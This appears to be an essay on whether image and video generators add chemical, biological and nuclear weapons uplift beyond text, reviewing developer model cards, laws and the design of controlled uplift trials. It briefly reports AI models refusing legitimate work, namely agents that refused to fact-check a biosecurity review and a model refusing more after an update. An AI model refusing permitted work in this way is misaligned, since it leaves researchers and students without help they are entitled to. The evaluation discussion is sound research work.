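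Google based this conclusion on what the model produced, which makes it stronger than OpenAI's argument about the first Sora. But the published findings cover only radiological and nuclear material, explosives and missiles, even though Google's heading also includes chemical and biological weapons. The findings therefore leave out laboratory biology, where Hong and colleagues suspected that demonstration might teach some skills better than text.

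Most of these videos would also have shown viewers what something looks like rather than how to do it. A labelled cross section conveys facts much as a textbook diagram does. False footage of an attack poses a different danger, since it could cause panic without teaching anyone anything. Google came closer to testing instructional video when it checked whether Veo 3 could make tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills. It found little evidence of risk there, partly because the model was still bad at producing readable text.

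A safety conclusion that relies on a model's inaccuracy can become outdated as soon as the model improves. Yet Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the company's approach to safety, and adds only that the company's tests found no decline in safety since Veo 3.1. This suggests that the new model doesn't break content rules more often, but a model could follow those rules equally well and still be much better at showing a technique.

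Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a newer kind of video model. Google says the model combines Gemini's intelligence with the company's media-generation models, so its scope likely includes scientific knowledge. The May card describes human and automated tests for harmful content but gives no CBRN result. Google withheld the ability to change what people say in edited videos while it worked out how to release that ability responsibly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a November 2026 card for the later Omni 1.2 Flash.

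### Using one model's results for another

Google's model cards for image models address severe risks using results from models that answer in text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which the image generator is based, had not reached any "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company's most capable model at the time. The company expected the image model to perform similarly, and inferred that it was unlikely to reach a critical level either.

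The inference is reasonable if the danger comes from facts. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the CBRN category as "information risks", and if a company's best model lacks the information to be dangerous, its image generator probably lacks it too. But the inference also assumes that people learn no more from a picture than from text with the same facts, which is disputed.

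People might also learn less from these models' pictures than from text. Google's list of known weaknesses for both models includes blurry small text, limited 3D reasoning and occasional confusion between left and right. Confusing left and right would be a serious fault in a picture showing someone where to put their hands. A test result from a text model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk from an image model, and only testing the images could show which.

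Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for CBRN if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI, so it includes existing videos but not chatbots. The definition covers uplift from any kind of output, which leaves room for tests of demonstration-style media.

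Google considers modality at an earlier stage, when it decides whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another full assessment. It also considers the version's size, origins and performance on general tests. A new form of output could therefore lead Google to reassess a model, although the assessment might still consist of text questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* directly considers the effect of one form of output, speech, and concludes that the model's voice did not meaningfully increase the risks in the company's Preparedness Framework. This conclusion is plausible for CBRN, because a spoken instruction contains much the same information as a written one, though a person with busy hands might find the spoken one easier to use.

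OpenAI's *GPT-Live* card reports that the company's safety advisers thought neither of two voice models could plausibly have high capability in any tracked category "when operating without delegation", which presumably means without passing requests to another model. The qualification matters for video too. A generator that knows little science could still present accurate science if a stronger model wrote its script, so testing the generator alone might miss the risk from the two together.

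The assessments differ so much in method that nobody can rank the models by them:

| Model | What the developer used | Published conclusion about CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | An argument about what video tools can do | No evidence of significant risk |
| Sora 2 | Nothing published | None |
| Veo 3 | A review of generated videos | Too inaccurate to help meaningfully |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Results from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach a critical level |
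| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | An expert's review of generated images | Some might help a novice |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Content-safety tests, with nothing specific to CBRN | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Written answers drawn inside images | Below the high threshold |

Only the reviews of Veo 3 and Images 2.0 considered what the pictures themselves showed. The two reviews reached different conclusions, but they also covered different weapons, so their conclusions aren't evidence that still images are more dangerous than video.

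### The Virology Capabilities Test

The word "multimodal" can be misleading when applied to the Virology Capabilities Test, because some questions include an image to interpret but the model answers in text. It usually does so by picking the correct statements from a list. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and their collaborators published the 322-question test in 2025 to measure how well AI models solve practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

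Images are therefore part of the input but not the output. The test can show whether a model understands a photograph of an experiment, as any assistant watching a novice through a camera would need to, but not whether the model could demonstrate the remedy. A model that can't draw could get full marks, and a video generator that made perfect demonstrations couldn't take the test unless somebody adapted it, as OpenAI did with its tests for Images 2.5.

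The designers wanted the questions to cover tacit knowledge as well as textbook facts. The questions can cover what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which experts could put into words but have never written down. But somebody has to put the knowledge into words before an answer can be marked, so the test can't cover somatic tacit knowledge, which is physical skill. A novice using a model that outscores every virologist may therefore still lack manual skill.

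The same problem affects tests of AI in biology more generally. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) announces a review of hundreds of papers that deals mostly with the gap between test results and an estimate of real-world risk. Part of that gap exists because somebody still has to carry out a correct answer, and the form of the answer could make that easier or harder.

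### What the law covers

Of these laws, the European Union's AI Act covers output types in the most detail. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can either generate language (including speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission acknowledged that image and video models usually have a narrower range of uses, but thought them flexible enough to include. A model that only transcribes speech is too specialised to count.

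Companies have further duties under the Act if their model poses "systemic risk", which is presumed when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and must consider their input and output modalities when it does. A powerful video generator could therefore face the stricter rules, but making videos wouldn't be enough on its own.

A voluntary code of practice, also from 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the stricter duties. Signatories commit to assess CBRN risk, among others, and to test their models in the modalities relevant to each risk. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a separate test of images or video, but each company decides which modalities are relevant. A company could reasonably choose text if it regards CBRN risk as a matter of information, but ought to choose video if it thinks novices mainly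 lack manual skill. The code lists studies of human uplift as a possible method but doesn't require one.

The Act also has rules about labelling generated images, audio and video. These rules are meant to prevent deception, so a correctly labelled video could still teach somebody a dangerous skill.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its main threshold much higher, at 10²⁶ calculations. It applies to models that developers trained on broad data and designed for "generality of output", and it has no separate rules for text, images or video. A very large model that can produce all three would be more likely to qualify than a specialised video generator, which might be too small or too narrow.

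For models that qualify, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level assistance in creating a CBRN weapon, and it doesn't limit that assistance to text. But it excludes information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. If a model turns a procedure that is public only as text into a video, the exclusion probably applies if "form" refers to the substance of the information, but the video might fall outside it if "form" also refers to the medium. The wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, although the exclusion would more clearly apply if a similar video were already online.

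New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. It puts duties on the developers of the largest models because of the severe harm those models could cause, and it doesn't set separate standards for text and video. Developers in both states therefore have to decide for themselves whether a new kind of output creates a new risk.

### Should developers judge the content or the medium?

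One reason to judge outputs by content alone is that a dangerous instruction is dangerous in any form, so a company that would refuse to write something should also refuse to draw it or read it aloud. A single policy for all outputs is easier to apply consistently, and text tests are cheap and allow comparisons between models. Text is also probably the more serious threat for now, because generated video still often gets procedures wrong.

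Separate safeguards for every medium could also block more legitimate work. Turner asked AI agents to fact-check the biosecurity review but got refusals from nearly every model, apparently because of the subject, and eventually did the checking by hand. Extra filters on images and video could similarly block teachers and students, who have good reasons to want demonstrations of laboratory technique.

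The main weakness of judging content alone is that content and medium aren't fully separable. A model might describe a technique well but show it badly, or the reverse. Written tests would also miss any advantage like the better coordination shown by the virtual reality group in the sterile medicines pilot.

Assessing the medium separately matters most when a developer relies on users' lack of manual skill as a safeguard. Suppose a company finds that its model can provide all the relevant facts, but argues that novices would still fail at the lab work. That argument might be right for a text chatbot but wrong once the same model can demonstrate techniques. The company couldn't defend the argument by testing the model's factual knowledge again.

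Content policies are also poorly suited to ordinary skills. If demonstrations give uplift, it may be mainly by teaching basic techniques taught in university courses, and a filter for dangerous material should not block those clips. Blocking them would harm many students and do little to stop a novice, who can watch similar clips on YouTube. Even if researchers proved that demonstrations help, developers might do better to tighten control of dangerous facts, or of access to materials and laboratories, than to restrict demonstrations.

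Filters also help only when people have to use the developer's service. People can run an open-weight model such as MiniMax H3 on their own computers without the developer's filters. Any assessment of what such a model's videos can teach should happen before release, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

On balance, developers should apply the same policy on dangerous facts to every kind of output, and test a medium separately when it could plausibly teach something that text can't. They would save effort by checking accuracy before recruiting novices for a trial, because novices would learn little from videos that leave out many of the steps. Google stopped after checking accuracy with Veo 3, which was reasonable for the weapons it reported on. OpenAI had less reason to stop there with Images 2.0, because its expert had found some of the images accurate enough to be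 worrying.

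## How could an evaluation measure the effect of the medium?

Researchers could measure the effect of the medium by randomly giving novices the same correct instructions in different forms, then having everyone attempt the same harmless task. To reliably detect a rise in success from 55% to 65%, each group would need about 373 people, more than twice as many as took part in the whole Active Site trial. Until someone runs such a trial, developers have to decide how to treat images and video without knowing how much the medium matters.

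### The groups

The task could be a craft or a routine exercise from a teaching laboratory. Five groups would cover the main comparisons.

| Group | What participants get | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Written instructions | The reference for the other groups |
| Recorded video | A film of someone following those instructions | Shows what seeing the action adds |
| Generated video | A model's film of the same steps | Shows whether generated footage teaches as well as a recording |
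| Responsive guidance | The same instructions, plus feedback on their work | Shows what feedback adds |
| Ordinary internet | Whatever they can find | Shows whether any of the aids beats what people already have |

An expert should list everything a learner needs to know and check each version against the list. Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice about DNA spoiled many attempts in the Active Site trial. One wrong step in the video could similarly make text look like the better medium.

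A video will still contain details that aren't on the list, such as how somebody holds a tool. Researchers could add a second text group whose instructions also describe every useful detail visible in the video. If this group does about as well as the video group, the video's advantage came mostly from extra information. If the video group still does better, seeing the action probably matters in itself.

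Correcting errors in the generated video also changes what the trial measures. A novice at home would get an uncorrected clip and might not notice the errors, so uncorrected clips are better for estimating the risk from today's models. Corrected clips show how well generated video could teach at its best, which is more useful for estimating the risk from more accurate models.

An assistant that both shows pictures and corrects mistakes differs from text in two ways, and a factorial design can separate their effects. Some people get text and others get video, and half of each group also gets feedback, so everyone counts towards both comparisons. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes the usual way to plan such a trial, which is to calculate the sample size for each treatment separately, averaging over the other. But finding out whether feedback helps video learners more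 than text learners would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

An ordinary-internet baseline is harder to define now that search results include AI-generated content. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial on reproducing computer-based research in which the comparison group could use documentation and forums but no AI. They had to add a short code to every Google search to turn off AI summaries. This code wouldn't keep AI-made clips out of a video search. Removing all such clips may be impossible and would make the baseline less realistic, so researchers might do better to record what people watch.

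Participants may also break the rules. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. One expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the comparison group usually can't get the drug. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, and an amnesty at the end so that participants could admit to cheating without being punished. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people assigned to work without AI said they had occasionally used it, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

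### Time, practice and confidence

Suppose a ten-minute video covers what most people can read in four minutes. If both groups get ten minutes with the instructions, the readers can go through them twice. If both groups get an hour to divide between instruction and practice as they like, the readers can start practising sooner. The cleanest test would give everyone the same instruction time and the same number of attempts at the task, perhaps 20 minutes and five attempts.

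A second test could let people divide an afternoon between studying and working however they wanted, which is closer to how they would learn at home. If the text group did better because they started working sooner, that would count as an advantage of text. The two tests measure different things, so researchers should decide in advance which one will give their main result.

Participants will know which medium they have, which could affect how hard they try. Most of the people Kardas and O'Brien surveyed thought watching was the most effective way to learn, so participants who get text may feel disadvantaged and give up earlier. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can keep assessors from knowing which group produced each sample. In the Active Site trial, two couriers collected samples labelled with random codes and mixed the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. The same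 method would work for a folded crane or a loaf of bread.

Researchers should also ask people how well they expect to do, because confidence may affect whether they attempt a task. But researchers shouldn't treat the answers as a measure of learning, since Kardas and O'Brien's volunteers grew more confident without getting better.

### Choosing the task

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose five criteria for a good task, which they list in order of importance: safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective.

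A safe task uses no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake could create any. A resolving task is one that very few or no people can complete without the aid. If most people succeed without it, the aid can raise the success rate only a little.

A representative task resembles something a person would have to do in a realistic case of misuse and uses similar equipment. Choosing representative tasks matters even more when comparing media than when testing chatbots, because the choice of task could decide the result in advance. For example, a trial of knot-tying alone would favour video. Researchers could use several harmless tasks with different mixtures of handling, measuring and checking, and publish their predictions for each one before starting.

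In a segmented task, someone who fails at one stage can still attempt the next, for example by using a sample the researchers prepared. Researchers learn more from each person this way, and could find that video helps at some stages and text at others. An objective task has a result that researchers can measure, so the score doesn't depend on an observer's opinion.

The Los Alamos team found that its task was too easy to show differences clearly, although experts had also helped people who got stuck. The team suggests making tasks harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. These changes could distort a comparison of media, because a time limit favours whichever instructions are quicker to use, and a mislabelled sample mostly tests whether people can diagnose a problem.

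### How many people?

Suppose 55% of people succeed with text, about the same share as succeeded at cell culture without AI in the Active Site trial. Researchers want to know whether video raises this to 65%. A standard formula, of the kind set out in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

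Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.55 and 0.65. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided 5% test, which means that if the medium made no difference, the trial would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 373 people per group, or 1,865 for all five groups. (A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 376.)

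Even that may be too few. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, because false positives could set a bad precedent in a young field. That threshold would raise the number to about 633 per group. It also notes that when researchers repeat social and behavioural science studies, the effects are typically less than half the size first reported.

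The Active Site trial had about 76 people per group. A trial of that size would have only about a 24% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65%. The observed difference would have to be about 15 points or more to be statistically significant, so any significant rise would exaggerate a true ten-point benefit by at least half.

The number needed also depends heavily on how hard the task is:

| Success with text | Success with video | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
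|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 432 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.0 | 40 |
| 55% | 65% | 1.18 | 373 |
| 55% | 60% | 1.09 | 1,531 |

Video doubles the success rate in both of the first two rows, but a trial of the harder task needs more than ten times as many people. So a task that almost nobody can complete with text is a good choice only if video helps a great deal. Otherwise, most people in both groups fail, and their results provide little information about the effect of video.

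This happened to Active Site. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with a one-sided test, they needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the large benefit they expected. But far fewer people completed the tasks than their pilot work had suggested. They later estimated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing all three core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising completion from 6.6% to about 17.5%, the chance would have been 73%.

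A task that 30% to 60% of people can complete with text would be a better starting point. Scoring each stage separately would also help. The researchers could use a larger pilot to check the success rate before committing to the full trial.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would put less emphasis on these calculations. They argue that people vary too much, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for uplift studies to depend on significance tests. They want detailed records of where people go wrong and how they use the aid. These records could help explain any effect of the medium, since they might show whether viewers copy a movement or only learn the order of the steps. But watching ten people closely can't establish whether video helps on average, so a trial also needs many participants.

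### Cost and time

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a five-group trial with 1,865 people would cost about $23 million. That estimate is probably far too high, because much of the cost is fixed and a trial of a harmless skill might take an afternoon instead of eight weeks. Luca Righetti writes in the February 2026 METR post on lessons from the trial that giving existing participants another AI model is straightforward. Reusing participants to compare media is harder, because someone who has learned the task from text can't start again as a novice with video.

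Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding skilled people to run such trials, since the Active Site trial needed a team of four for more than a year. Trials this long also fit poorly with the pace of model releases. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti therefore proposes thorough trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between.

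That schedule might suit a comparison of media well, because part of the result should still hold when new models are released. How much people learn from a correct film of a movement depends mostly on people, so a new video generator won't change it. Whether a particular model can produce a correct film changes with each release, but developers can test that cheaply without recruiting novices. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest running a few large studies to find out where uplift happens, then using the findings to create simulated video, audio and text that researchers can use to test later models.

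Films are also easier than chatbots to keep the same throughout a trial. Researchers can make all the clips before they start, so every participant sees the same thing, whereas a chatbot may change without warning. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In a long study, such a change would give people who joined late a different aid from those who joined early.

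### Could experts predict the result instead?

Asking experts would be much cheaper than running a trial, but their record isn't encouraging. Parry and colleagues collected predictions for the Active Site trial before anyone knew the outcome:

| | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
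| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were the furthest from the actual success rates. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

The virologists did better at predicting the relative effect of AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.33 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply about twice as likely. Hong and colleagues' statistical model later gave 1.32 for the core tasks, though with wide uncertainty. Virologists may therefore be reasonable judges of how much an aid will help, even if they are poor at predicting how many novices will succeed. With only one trial, the close match could easily be luck.

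The forecasts also give a rough idea of what a trial might be worth. After seeing the results, forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage at about 0.2%, down from 0.3%. They had also given a median forecast of 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the difference between 0.3% and 0.7% would be $4 billion in expected damage that year. These numbers are guesses, and they concern AI help in general, not demonstrations. Even so, a $20 million trial would be good value if it had a small chance of preventing a risk of that size.

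### What should evaluators do in the meantime?

Developers could assume that the same content carries the same risk in any medium and rely on their text tests, which would take almost no extra work. If demonstrations give much more uplift than text, the victims of a successful attack would bear the consequences, and developers would be slow to discover the error because text tests can't reveal it. If demonstrations give less uplift than text, developers would restrict images and video that were too inaccurate to help anyone.

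Another option is to test each medium. Only this could settle the question, but it is slow, and a small trial could do harm if people treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers have to pick one route to study, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. A false alarm could also do harm by leading developers to restrict useful teaching videos for years.

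Developers could also add precautionary safeguards before they have the evidence. These safeguards can wrongly refuse requests from legitimate users, such as students and researchers, as happened to Turner. Righetti argues that building safeguards early can reduce this problem, because developers have time to find and fix wrongful refusals. Safeguards take months to build, so a developer who waited for a worrying trial result might have to delay a release or go ahead without them.

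The best choice depends partly on whether the developer can undo a mistake. A company that runs a video model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later. It could therefore reasonably release the model with its existing content rules while a trial runs, provided the risk in the meantime is low. Righetti warns that this reasoning fails for releases that developers can't reverse, such as those of open-weight models.

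### How much should researchers publish?

Detailed results could help an attacker even if every task was harmless, because a table showing which kinds of step people learn better from video would help them decide what to look for. More representative tasks make the trial more informative but also increase this risk. Before releasing its results, Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing them.

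Secrecy also makes evaluations harder to check. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees were unlikely to be published, for security or commercial reasons. One interviewee complained that model cards often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers make stronger claims only when others can verify them. It treats public sharing as a step towards independent verification, so a trial that withheld its materials would rank low even if outside experts had checked everything.

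That seems too strict for this subject. Researchers could publish the design, the number of participants, and the overall success rates with their uncertainty, and let a few independent reviewers see the results for each step. They should agree on these rules before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, a company could cite security to withhold a result that was merely embarrassing.
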